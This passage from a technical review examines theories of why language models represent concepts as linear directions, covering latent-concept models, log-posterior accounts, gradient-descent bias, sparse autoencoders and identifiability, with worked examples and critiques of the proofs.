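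A text settles a concept if the concept has the same value in every setting that could have produced the text, and leaves it open otherwise. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty and leaves gender open. The text affects the prediction only through the concepts it settles, so the probability of each token is the probability of its setting given those concepts' values. Each of the m concepts can be 0, 1 or open, so there are 3^m kinds of context, and all texts of one kind share a single context vector.

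For example, suppose royalty and gender are independent, 20% of people in the text are royal, and 60% are female. The table gives the next-token probabilities for four of the nine kinds of context.

| What the text settles | "man" | "woman" | "king" | "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Royal | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Commoner | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Female | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

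"Queen" is 1.5 times as likely as "king" in both of the first two rows. In the latent conditional model, a text can only rule out some settings and scale up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so the odds within a counterfactual pair stay the same unless the text gives at least one of the two tokens a probability of zero. Real text can shift these odds without ruling out either token. For example, a story set in a convent makes "woman" more likely relative to "man" without making "man" impossible.

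### Theorem 3 and its proof

Theorem 3 derives parallel differences from this model for one concept at a time. Take gender, and let α be the log-odds of female against male over all settings, log[p(female)/p(male)]. In the example, α = log 1.5 = 0.41. The theorem assumes that the trained model reproduces this value for every gender pair after every text x that leaves gender open:

λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α

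λ(x)·(γ("woman") − γ("man")) = α

Let S be the space that the context vectors of these texts span. Any vector is the sum of a part inside S, called its projection onto S, and a part at right angles to S. By the theorem, the projections of all gender differences onto S are parallel.

The proof is the earlier argument for fixed log-odds with β = 1, restricted to texts that leave gender open. Both equations have the same right-hand side, so the vector obtained by subtracting one token difference from the other is orthogonal to S. The two token differences therefore have the same projection onto S. This holds for any two gender pairs, however many other concepts there are. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the projections are parallel, but their proof also establishes that they are equal.

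### Where the theorem has no force

The projection removes any part of a difference that has no effect on texts that leave gender open. This avoids the infinite log-odds of texts that settle gender, but gender matters most for the next word in those texts. The shared projection has the same inner product, α, with every remaining text, so it reflects how common each gender is but does not distinguish one text from another.

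If the concept is balanced, with male and female equally likely, the constant α is log 1, which is 0. Each projected difference then lies in S and is at right angles to everything in S, so it is the zero vector. Zero vectors count as parallel, so the theorem is true but does not restrict the directions.

A model can predict well and satisfy Theorem 3 even if its two gender differences, "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man", are at right angles. In a small example that omits the coordinates encoding royalty, these differences are (0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 8), and every text that leaves gender open has the context vector (1, 0, 0). Both log-odds are 0 after such texts, as a balanced concept requires. A text that settles only that the person is female can have the context vector (1, 1, 1), which gives both pairs a log-odds of 8, so the female word is about 3,000 times as likely as the male one. A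 text about a royal woman can have (1, 1, 0), which favours "queen" over "king" by the same factor.

The theorem's assumption also covers cases where the data don't determine the log-odds. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the words "man" and "woman" both have a true probability of zero, so their ratio is undefined. A model that gives them probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² predicts almost as well as one that gives both 10⁻⁹, but the theorem still requires their log-odds to equal α. Jiang and colleagues argue that independent concepts satisfy this condition because their joint probability is a product, but the argument holds only where the probabilities are above zero.

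Such cases outnumber the others as the number of concepts grows. With seven concepts, 729 kinds of context leave gender open, and a given gender pair is possible in only 64 of them. Two gender pairs that differ in all six other concepts are both possible only in the context that leaves every concept open. In the table, the first row is the only context that leaves gender open and allows all four of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". For the other contexts, the condition is an assumption about how the model treats impossible words, and it does not follow from the independence of the concepts.

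### Concepts that depend on each other

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues extend the theorem to concepts with neighbours in the graph. They consider only texts that leave gender open and settle all of its neighbours. After such a text, every gender pair's log-odds must equal those of female against male given the neighbours' values. The projected gender differences then lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of neighbours. This is one dimension with no neighbours, as in Theorem 3, and 32 with five. With 12 neighbours the bound is 4,096, the full dimension of LLaMA-2 7B, so it no longer restricts the differences in that model.

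The proof again proves more than the theorem states. The condition sets a log-odds that depends on the text but is the same for every gender pair, so subtracting one pair's log-odds from another's still gives zero, and the projections are still equal. As before, this relies on impossible words.

Suppose that 30% of royals and 60% of commoners are female. After a text that establishes that a person is royal, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The condition requires the same value for "woman" against "man", even though neither word can follow that text. Without this requirement, no text covered by the theorem could be followed by words from both pairs, so the theorem would give no reason for the difference within one pair to be related to the difference within the other.

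The context that settles none of the concepts allows both pairs, but the appendix theorem covers only contexts that settle royalty. In this context, the true log-odds is −0.85 for "queen" against "king" and 0.41 for "woman" against "man". If one pair's vector difference were a positive multiple of the other's, the two log-odds would have the same sign. A model that predicts this context correctly therefore cannot have an exact gender direction.

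### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict to require matching log-odds in every context, and their simulations produced concept directions without this requirement. They therefore turn to gradient descent, which trains a network by changing its numbers in small steps to reduce its prediction error. Their argument uses the texts that Theorem 3 leaves out. After a text that settles only that the person is female, every male word has a probability of zero, so training keeps raising the log-odds of every gender pair. A text that settles only "male" keeps lowering them. Theorem 4 fixes the context vectors of these two texts and trains the token differences. Every difference is therefore trained on the same task, and all of them converge to the direction that separates the two context vectors by the widest margin. In the earlier example, the context vectors could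 be (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and both perpendicular differences would then turn towards (0, 1, 1). Theorem 5 trains the context vectors as well, and the token differences and the context difference then converge to one shared direction, provided that all the vectors start with equal length and at right angles. Both theorems cover one concept and two contexts, treat each token difference as a vector that training can change freely, replace the usual training loss with a simpler exponential one, and describe the limit of endless training.

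Theorem 4 rests on a general result about classifiers that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They also proved that the direction converges very slowly and keeps changing long after the prediction error has become tiny. The limit therefore indicates where training is heading, but a real model may stop well before reaching it. Theorem 4 states only that the two context vectors must differ, but it also needs neither to be a positive multiple of the other. Otherwise, no token difference can have a positive inner product with the first and a negative one with the second.

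Other work supports the idea that impossible continuations shape the directions. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) studied a model whose context vectors can each take any value. Late in training, its logits split into two parts. One stays bounded and encodes how often each possible token follows a text. The other keeps growing and depends only on which tokens can follow. Texts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore end up with context vectors in nearly the same direction, even if the frequencies differ. A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories matched this prediction. The analysis requires d to be at least as large as the vocabulary, which was true of this transformer (d = 128, with 104 tokens) but is not true of large language models, which have many more tokens than dimensions.

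This approach can recover concepts without assuming them. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) built a small dataset of unfinished sentences, such as "The organism that grows roots is", each followed by the plants or animals that fit. They then made a table that recorded only which words could follow each text. The strongest pattern in the table separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

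### Simulations with random concepts

Jiang and colleagues tested their model on artificial data. They drew random dependency graphs for three to seven concepts and set each concept's probabilities, given the concepts that influence it, to random values between 0.3 and 0.7. They then sampled settings of the concepts, hid a random selection of the values and trained a model to predict the full setting from the visible ones. The hidden values represent open concepts. The trained model consisted of a table of context vectors and a table of token vectors, with no layers. Each vector had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

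For each concept, the table lists the measured cosines between differences that should share a direction. The last column compares token differences with context differences for the same concept.

| Concepts | Runs | Among token differences | Among context differences | Token against context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
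| 6 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Random vectors would give averages near zero. The cosines rose quickly as the prediction error fell. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, gave similar results, with averages between 0.91 and 0.996.

These results are evidence that log-odds are not the only cause of concept directions. The concepts in the simulations depended on each other at random, so different pairs for the same concept generally had different log-odds, as in the example with −0.85 and 0.41. A theory based only on matching log-odds gives no reason to expect the almost parallel differences that the simulations produced. The probabilities alone also cannot explain why the cosine in the last column, between a token difference and a context difference, was close to 1, because a change of coordinates can alter this cosine while leaving every prediction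 the same.

The sign conflict is compatible with the high cosines because two directions can be nearly the same without being identical. Suppose the first coordinate responds to texts that leave gender open and the second to texts that settle it. Two differences of (−0.85, 10) and (0.41, 10) then give the correct, opposite log-odds after the open texts, but their cosine is 0.99. The second coordinate is much larger because training pushes it towards infinity, while the first only has to match a small number.

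The design of the simulations favours this outcome. Each concept has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 given the concepts that influence it, so its conditional log-odds stay between −0.85 and 0.85, and the part that differs between pairs tends to be small. Random hiding also ensures that many training contexts determine each concept's value. The results show that near-parallel differences can arise without matching log-odds, but they do not measure how much each cause contributes to such differences in a language model.

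Even the gradient-descent account depends on which contexts are used in training. In an illustration with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained only on contexts that settle the first two and leave the third open. The differences for the second concept were parallel among tokens with the same value of the first concept, but not between tokens with different values. If the first concept is royalty and the second is gender, royals and commoners would have different gender directions. Training on every kind of context removed this split.

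Training on every kind of context is impossible in practice, because ten concepts already allow 59,049 kinds. The researchers therefore ran ten-concept simulations with at most 50 or 100 randomly chosen patterns of hidden values. The cosines still averaged 0.96 to 0.97 among token differences and 0.92 to 0.95 among context differences. Using fewer dimensions than concepts lowered the cosines only slightly.

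Removing settings weakened the alignment more. This case is the closest to real vocabularies, which lack tokens for most combinations of concepts. With 10 concepts and some settings missing, the average cosine was 0.95 among token differences but 0.78 among context differences. With 12 concepts, the averages were 0.90 and 0.55. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger simulations may have needed more training, or that the missing settings created new zero probabilities that pulled the vectors in other directions.

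### Why different concepts came out perpendicular

The directions of different concepts were nearly perpendicular in the simulations, which the probabilities alone cannot explain either.

Part of it does follow from the model. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the same after a text that determines no concepts as after one that determines only royalty. By the log-odds identity, the difference between the two context vectors must then have zero inner product with γ("queen") − γ("king"), so a token difference for gender is perpendicular to a context difference for royalty. If gradient descent has also aligned the token and context directions of each concept, the token directions for gender and royalty must be perpendicular.

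Jiang and colleagues prove the first step only for concepts that the graph does not connect. The step also holds for connected concepts in their model, because fixing the value of the royalty concept never changes the odds between "queen" and "king" unless it rules out both words. This helps explain why the simulated directions were nearly perpendicular whatever the graph looked like.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

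The new prediction for real language models is that a concept's context differences align with its token differences. Park and colleagues had not tested this, because they computed their context directions from token directions. Jiang and colleagues measured context directions in LLaMA-2 7B from pairs of texts.

They first took passages from books and their translations for French–Spanish, French–German, English–French and German–Spanish. For each language pair, they sampled 150 passages and removed those with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens. They then compared the average difference between the context vectors with the average token difference for each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The matching language concept generally scored high, other language concepts scored nearly as high, and unrelated concepts scored low.

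The alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. The highest cosines were roughly 0.35 for French–Spanish, 0.3 for French–German, 0.2 for German–Spanish and 0.16 for English–French. These are well above the typical cosine of 0.016 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, but far below 1, the value for the shared direction that Theorem 5 predicts in the limit. The cosines are also absolute values, so a vector pointing the wrong way would have scored as well as one pointing the right way.

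The second test used the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun. One pair is "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy" in place of "weak". The researchers kept pairs in which the changed word comes near the end. They compared the difference between the two sentences' vectors with the difference between the vectors of the changed words. The average cosine was 0.042 when the words belonged to the sentences and 0.011 when they came from another pair, with maximums of 0.161 and 0.081. Matching pairs aligned better on average, but most of the difference between two sentence vectors lay in other directions.

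Jiang and colleagues also looked for the Winograd pairs that best matched any of the 27 concepts. Two of the top three matches were reasonable, with "wide"/"narrow" and "short"/"tall" both matching small⇒big at cosines of about 0.3. The highest cosine, 0.311, was between male⇒female and a pair of sentences that call someone "a very charming woman" or "a very charming baby". They consider this match plausible because all four words describe attributes of a person, but the sentences describe people of different ages, a mother and a baby, and the context makes both female. They attribute the low cosines to the complexity of natural language and to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension.

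## Context vectors as log-probabilities of hidden concepts

In the latent conditional model of Jiang and colleagues, a text either settles a concept or leaves it fully open. The hidden-concept model that Liu and colleagues use in *I Predict Therefore I Am* also allows for partial evidence, which makes one value of a concept likely but not certain. They argue that a context vector encodes how probable each combination of hidden concepts is:

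λ(x) ≈ A·[log p(c|x)] + b

Here c is a setting of the concepts, and the bracketed vector contains the log-posterior of every setting. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text.

The concepts can have any finite number of values and depend on each other in any way. Several settings of the concepts can produce the same text or token, so neither has to determine the setting. The main restriction is that the text affects the next token only through the setting, so everything in the text that affects the next token, even a character's name, has to count as a concept.

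### Derivation from Bayes' rule

Because the text affects the token y only through c, Bayes' rule gives, for every setting c,

p(y|x) = p(c|x) p(y|c) / p(c|x, y)

Take logarithms and average both sides over the settings, with weights p(c|y). The left side does not depend on c, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b_y − h_y(x)

The term b_y is the average of log p(y|c), and h_y(x) is the average of log p(c|x, y). Of these two terms, only h_y(x) depends on the text.

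If the model has learned the true probabilities, the left side equals λ(x)·γ(y) − log Z(x). Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes log Z(x):

λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − [h_y(x) − h_y₀(x)]

The sum over c is the signal, and the last bracket is the remainder. Substituting d different tokens for y gives d equations for the d coordinates of λ(x). Let G be the matrix whose columns are the d token differences, and let D be the matrix whose rows are the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀). Solving the equations gives A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹D. The formula for λ(x) is exact except for the remainder.

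### The conditions

Liu and colleagues use four conditions to solve the equations and remove the remainder:

- Diversity: there are d + 1 tokens for which G has an inverse.
- Approximate invertibility: the text and the next token together almost determine the setting. If c* is the most likely setting, then ε = 1 − p(c*|x, y) approaches 0.
- Total variation: the distance TV = ½ Σ_c |p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)| approaches 0 faster than 1/|log ε|. Swapping one of the chosen tokens for another then barely changes the probabilities of the settings.
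- Coverage: log p(c|x, y) and log p(c|x, y₀) differ by less than δ, and δ approaches 0.

The proof bounds the remainder by roughly 2·TV·|log ε| + δ, which approaches 0 under these conditions.

### A case with four log-posteriors

When each token determines its setting, the formula is exact even without the last two conditions. The weights p(c|y) are then 1 for one setting and 0 for the rest, so h_y(x) = log 1 = 0. Several tokens may still share a setting.

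For example, suppose the only concepts are royalty and gender, and the only tokens are "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Let d = 3, and place "man" at (0, 0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0, 0), "king" at (0, 1, 0) and "queen" at (0, 0, 1). With "man" as the reference token, G is the identity matrix, and A = D has the rows (−1, 1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 1).

Suppose the four settings have posterior probabilities of 0.32, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.12 given a text. The log-posteriors are −1.14, −0.73, −2.53 and −2.12. Multiplying these by A gives λ(x) = (0.41, −1.39, −0.98), which are the log-odds of "woman", "king" and "queen" against "man".

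Each row of A adds up to 0, both in the example and in general, because p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) each add up to 1 over the settings. Adding the same number to all log-posteriors therefore does not change λ(x), so A has no inverse, even if it is square. No information is lost in the example, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. Liu and colleagues call the linear transformation invertible in their abstract on the conference site, but no longer do so in the preprint's abstract. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a stricter form of the theorem that requires the matrix of differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) to be square and invertible over all settings, which is impossible for any distribution.

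### Directions, steering and probes

Concept directions require a further step, from settings to single concepts. If the concepts are independent given the text, the log-posterior of a setting is the sum of the log-posteriors of its concept values. For yes-or-no concepts, the formula then simplifies to

λ(x) = Σ_k o_k(x) v_k + b

where o_k(x) is the log-odds of concept k given the text, and v_k is the sum of A's columns for the settings in which concept k has the value 1. In the example, v is (1, 0, 1) for female and (0, 1, 1) for royal. The log-odds are 0.41 for female and −1.39 for royal, which again gives (0.41, −1.39, −0.98).

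Two texts that differ only in the log-odds of female now have context vectors that differ by a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so gender has a context direction. Adding t times this direction to λ(x) gives the context vector of a text in which the log-odds of female is higher by t. This raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by t and leaves the log-odds of "king" against "man" unchanged.

A linear probe for gender needs a weight vector w with w·v = 1 when v is the gender direction and w·v = 0 when v is the direction of any other concept. Such a vector exists only if the gender direction is not a weighted sum of the other directions. A model can therefore have exact probes for at most d concepts at once. In Liu and colleagues' account, the same matrix A produces the directions, the steering vectors and the probes.

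### Small doubts that change the directions

All three results rely on the concepts being independent given the text. Liu and colleagues derive approximate independence by showing that the KL divergence between the true posterior and the product of the single-concept posteriors approaches 0 as the concepts' values become certain given the text. But this divergence gives little weight to unlikely combinations of values, whose log-probabilities can have a large effect on λ(x).

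The table continues the example with four texts, each of which almost settles both concepts. In the middle column, the text leaves independent 1% doubts about the two concepts, so the correct setting has probability 0.98 and the setting that is wrong about both has probability 0.0001. In the last column, each of the three wrong settings has probability 0.01.

| The text describes | λ(x), independent doubts | λ(x), equal doubts |
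|---|---|---|
| a male commoner | (−4.6, −4.6, −9.2) | (−4.6, −4.6, −4.6) |
| a female commoner | (4.6, −4.6, 0) | (4.6, 0, 0) |
| a male royal | (−4.6, 4.6, 0) | (0, 4.6, 0) |
| a female royal | (4.6, 4.6, 9.2) | (0, 0, 4.6) |

With independent doubts, changing male to female adds (9.2, 0, 9.2) for both commoners and royals. With equal doubts, it adds (9.2, 4.6, 4.6) for commoners and (0, −4.6, 4.6) for royals, so gender has no shared direction. The KL divergence from independence is only 0.03 in the last column. As the three doubts shrink while staying equal, the divergence approaches 0, but the two gender differences still point in different directions.

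Even when the text makes the hidden concepts nearly certain, this theorem therefore still needs them not to interact, including in settings that the text has almost ruled out. The log-odds argument makes the same assumption about royalty and gender in the next-token probabilities.

### The error and the signal vanish together

Most tokens do not determine a setting, and the remainder matters for these tokens. Suppose the only concept is the season, summer and winter are equally common, "warm" is three times as likely in summer as in winter, and "cold" is three times as likely in winter as in summer. The table compares the true log-odds of "warm" against "cold" with the formula's value without the remainder.

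| Probability of summer given the text | True log-odds | Formula without remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 2.30 |
| 0.9999 | 1.10 | 4.61 |

The true value cannot exceed log 3 = 1.10, because "warm" is at most three times as likely as "cold" even when the season is certain. The formula has no such limit, because the log-posterior of winter falls towards minus infinity as winter's probability approaches zero. The approximation is good when the text gives little evidence about the season and gets worse as the text makes the season clear, but the theorem is about texts that make the concepts clear.

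The total-variation condition is meant to prevent this divergence. In the example, it requires "warm" and "cold" to depend less and less on the season. But this shrinks both columns of log-odds together. When the probability of summer is 0.99, the formula still gives more than twice the true value, no matter how weak the dependence is. As the dependence approaches zero, the true log-odds becomes linear in the probability of summer, not in its logarithm.

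The same problem arises in the general proof, which splits the remainder into two parts:

first part = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x, y)

second part = Σ_c p(c|y₀) [log p(c|x, y) − log p(c|x, y₀)]

By Bayes' rule, log p(c|x, y) equals log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(y|x). Substituting this into the first part gives the signal plus a constant, because log p(y|x) does not depend on c and the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) sum to 0. Substituting it into the second part gives a constant minus the log-odds of y against y₀.

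The total-variation condition makes the first part approach 0, so the signal approaches a constant. The coverage condition makes the second part approach 0, so the log-odds also approaches a constant. If the log-odds of each of the d + 1 tokens does not change with the text, the diversity condition implies that λ(x) does not change either. In the limit, the theorem therefore holds only because neither side of the formula depends on the text. Shorter token vectors would make λ(x) longer, but they would enlarge the signal and the remainder by the same factor.

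A lemma in *Concept Component Analysis* illustrates the problem. It uses the total-variation condition to prove that Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) approaches 0. This sum is the signal, but the paper's main proof cites the lemma to justify dropping the remainder.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions in a real model. They trained probes for 27 concepts and rescaled their outputs to sum to 1, as a stand-in for the posterior. The total-variation distances from a reference concept were at most 0.29, and the product TV·|log ε| was at most 0.09. But the estimate of ε was 0.75, far from the 0 that the theorem assumes, and the product was small largely because |log 0.75| is only 0.29. The rescaling also treats the 27 concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be both plural and French.

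The formula can still be useful outside this limit, in two cases that the theorem's conditions don't cover. It is exact for tokens that determine their settings, where the total-variation distance between tokens with different settings is 1, the maximum. It is approximately correct for texts that barely change the probabilities of the settings.

### More settings than dimensions

The list of log-posteriors doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no concept. Twelve concepts have 4,096 settings, which equals the number of dimensions in LLaMA-2 7B, and twenty have more than a million. The current form of the theorem allows the list to be much longer than the context vector, because A can have far more columns than rows. But different lists of log-posteriors can then give the same context vector, so the vector no longer determines the probability of every setting.

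Even a complete list would not give a linear probe for every concept. The probability of "female" is the sum of the probabilities of all female settings, so its logarithm requires exponentiating the log-posteriors, adding them and taking the logarithm again. *Concept Component Analysis* makes this point about the earlier theorem and proposes a version that uses one list per concept:

λ(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁|x); log p(c₂|x); …] + b

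For ten yes-or-no concepts, the combined list has 20 entries instead of 1,024. The shorter list depends on the same inference from certainty to independence, so the example with equal doubts is a counterexample here too.

The paper tested this version on artificial data with five yes-or-no concepts. The context vectors had 10 dimensions, enough for the shorter list but not for all 32 settings, and linear probes were 92% accurate. A model can therefore make concepts linearly readable without a dimension for every setting, but this result doesn't show that the vectors contain log-posteriors, because a probe can separate two groups of vectors whatever formula produced them.

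### Simulations and probes

Liu and colleagues ran similar simulations. They drew random dependency graphs for four to eight yes-or-no concepts, converted the concept values into observed variables, and trained a small network to predict a hidden variable from the others. Linear probes worked well whether the graphs had few or many dependencies. In a separate test with three concepts, accuracy rose as the observed variables revealed more about the concepts. The researchers had predicted this, but almost any theory predicts that a probe will do better when its input contains more information. They measured classification accuracy rather than comparing the context vectors directly with the log-posteriors, which they could have calculated because they chose all the probabilities themselves.

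Their main test on language models used Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. For each concept, they calculated the average difference between the vectors of its word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", and trained a probe to tell the two sides of the pairs apart. They scaled all vectors to length 1 and took the dot product of each difference with each probe vector. In models from the Pythia, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, the 27-by-27 table of results resembled the identity matrix, with high values where the difference and the probe belonged to the same concept and low values elsewhere.

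The pattern remained when the researchers used half of the word pairs for the differences and the other half for the probes, but disappeared when they shuffled the labels. Eight other sets of pairs, for contrasts such as positive and negative or authentic and fake, gave similar results. The alignment therefore reflects something that word pairs for the same concept share.

The evidence is weaker on the source of that shared structure. A logistic probe that starts from zero takes its first step exactly along the difference between the two class averages, whatever the vectors encode, so some alignment between probes and differences comes from the training method. Low similarity between the directions of unrelated concepts is also common in thousands of dimensions. The gradient-descent account of Jiang and colleagues also predicts shared directions, and they would also appear in a network that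 encodes probabilities instead of their logarithms.

The theorem requires the inner product of a concept's difference and its probe to be 1 before scaling. Scaling both vectors to unit length turns this product into a cosine, which the theorem does not predict to be near 1. A perfect probe can point in a different direction from the concept's difference, as with "cat" and "happy", so low cosines would not have refuted the theorem.

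A sharper test would use texts that give gradually stronger evidence for a concept. If context vectors are linear in log-posteriors, moving from 99% to 99.99% certainty should change them about as much as moving from 50% to 99%. If they are linear in the probabilities, moving from 99% to 99.99% should barely change them.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or feature, matches one concept. Liu and colleagues argue that a feature for a single concept should track that concept's log-posterior, which they estimate with a probe.

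They trained four types of autoencoder on the last-layer vectors of Pythia models, each with 32,768 features, and found the best-matching feature for each of the 27 concepts. The average correlations were between 0.69 and 0.77 in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The highest came from a new type with a penalty that encourages features to share structure. They conclude that existing autoencoders do not fully separate the concepts.

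This conclusion assumes the theorem is true. A correlation below 0.8 could also mean that the probes estimate the log-posteriors badly or that the vectors do not contain them. The comparison also correlates the exponential of each feature with the probe's raw score. If the theory is right, the exponential is a probability and the raw score is a log-odds, so even a perfect feature could score below 1. The best result in the largest model, 0.995, could be a chance match, because it was for pronoun⇒possessive, which has only four word pairs, and there were 32,768 features to choose from.

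*Concept Component Analysis* uses the theory to design a replacement for these autoencoders. The new method looks for features that behave like log-posteriors, so it encourages few large values among the features' exponentials rather than among the features themselves. One version reached an average correlation of 0.81 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Across 113 classification tasks with few training examples, it often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. The method replaces the exponential with smoother functions to keep training stable. Using the true exponential required limiting the size of the vectors, and gave a correlation of 0.70 to 0.71 in the smallest model, compared with 0.73 for the smoother function. The gains may therefore come more from the network's design than from the logarithm in the theorem.

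### Continuous concepts

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) starts from continuous concepts, such as how red an object is. Each data point X comes from a hidden vector Z through a function f, which can be highly nonlinear but maps different hidden vectors to different data points. A simple concept is a vector a, and its value is the inner product a·Z. The hidden vectors of all data points with the same value b therefore lie in an affine subspace, a flat slice of the hidden space. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from internal vectors, also works mainly with affine subspaces.

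To model a collection of dark red objects, Rajendran and colleagues filter a general dataset by a noisy measurement of redness. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², the log-odds that a data point comes from the filtered dataset and not the general one is

−(a·Z)²/(2σ²) + b(a·Z)/σ² + constant

This is highest when a·Z equals b and falls as a·Z moves away from b in either direction, so an object can be too red for the collection. But in a softmax model, moving along a concept direction keeps raising the log-odds of the concept's tokens.

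The main theorem gives conditions under which such datasets determine the concepts, up to order, scale and offset. For n simple concepts, n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets, including one unfiltered, are typically enough. Five concepts therefore need about seven datasets, even if the hidden space has 1,000 dimensions. With n + 1 filtered datasets, a weighted sum of the log-odds can cancel all the squared terms and leave a linear function of the concept values. In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values matched the true ones closely, with R² between 0.94 and 0.99.

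Linearity is part of the theorem's definition of a concept, so the theorem does not explain why language models represent concepts linearly. Rajendran and colleagues base this definition on experimental evidence for linear representations. For language models, they assume that training has already found the hidden space, up to a linear transformation.

They then use the framework to explain why steering with average differences works. Averaging the differences between the vectors of true and false answers should cancel everything unrelated to truth and leave a vector parallel to a. But a acts as a probe for a concept, so whether it is parallel to a steering vector depends on the choice of coordinates. In LLaMA 7B, steering with the average difference raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 28.8%. Giving more weight to examples similar to the question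 raised accuracy to 29.5% but changed the model's other predictions more.

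## Whether equal predictions force equal linear structure

Linear concept directions appear in models that different groups have trained from different random starting values. This may be because the models learn to make the same predictions, and equal predictions force equal linear structure. Identifiability theory is the study of how far a model's output probabilities determine its internals. These probabilities never determine every parameter of a neural network, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. They constrain the last-layer vectors more tightly.

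### The only freedom is a linear map

A model's probabilities stay the same if we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + b and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. Conversely, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models of dimension d assign the same probabilities and satisfy the diversity condition, their vectors can differ only by such a change.

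The proof uses the log-odds identity once for each dimension. Call the second model's vectors λ′ and γ′. Choose d + 1 tokens y₀, …, y_d whose d differences from y₀ are linearly independent in both models. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for each of these tokens and every text x,

λ(x)·(γ(yᵢ) − γ(y₀)) = λ′(x)·(γ′(yᵢ) − γ′(y₀))

Let G be the matrix whose columns are the d token differences in the first model, and G′ the same for the second. The d equations then read Gᵀλ(x) = G′ᵀλ′(x). Both matrices have inverses, so

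λ′(x) = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀλ(x)

λ′(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), where A = G′G⁻¹ is the same for every text. Because the context vectors span the space, substituting this into the log-odds of any other token y gives γ′(y) − γ′(y₀) = A(γ(y) − γ(y₀)).

When d = 2, the positions of three tokens determine the map. In the earlier example, the positions of "king", "roi" and "queen" in an equivalent model therefore determine the position of "reine".

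Roeder and colleagues consider the diversity condition mild because randomly initialized vectors satisfy it almost surely if there are at least d + 1 tokens, though training could still lead to vectors that violate it. *All or None*, by Marconato and colleagues, shows that only one of the two models has to satisfy the condition. That model's context vectors span d dimensions, which would be impossible if the matrix relating them to the other model's vectors were not invertible.

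### Parts of the vectors that do nothing

Marconato and colleagues also drop the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same dimension. A vector can then have parts that never affect a prediction. For example, suppose d = 3, every context vector has the form (a, b, 0), and every token difference has the form (0, u, v). The log-odds is always bu, so a and v have no effect, and a one-dimensional model that stores only b and u makes the same predictions.

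In general, the context vectors span one subspace and the token differences span another. Projecting the token-difference subspace onto the context subspace gives M, the used part of the context vectors. The reverse projection gives N, the used part of the token differences. In the example, M and N are both the second coordinate axis. M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of the table of log-odds for every token against y₀ after every text, so it depends only on the model's probabilities.

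Theorem 5 states that two models, of any dimensions, are distribution-equivalent exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of their vectors that affect predictions and preserve the log-odds. The rest of each vector can be anything. In one of the paper's examples, three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their differences are all vertical, so the first coordinate of a context vector has no effect on predictions. A second model adds a cosine wave to that coordinate. Context vectors that lie on a straight line in the first model lie on a wavy curve in the second, but both models make the same predictions.

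Theorem 15 applies this to concept directions. If two token differences are parallel within N in one model, the corresponding differences are parallel within N in every equivalent model. This also follows because differences are parallel within N exactly when their log-odds are proportional, and equivalent models have the same log-odds. When components outside N are included, differences can be parallel in one model but not in an equivalent one. In the earlier example with the differences (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −4), setting both third coordinates to 0 gives an equivalent model in which the differences are identical.

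### Asking the model about the text

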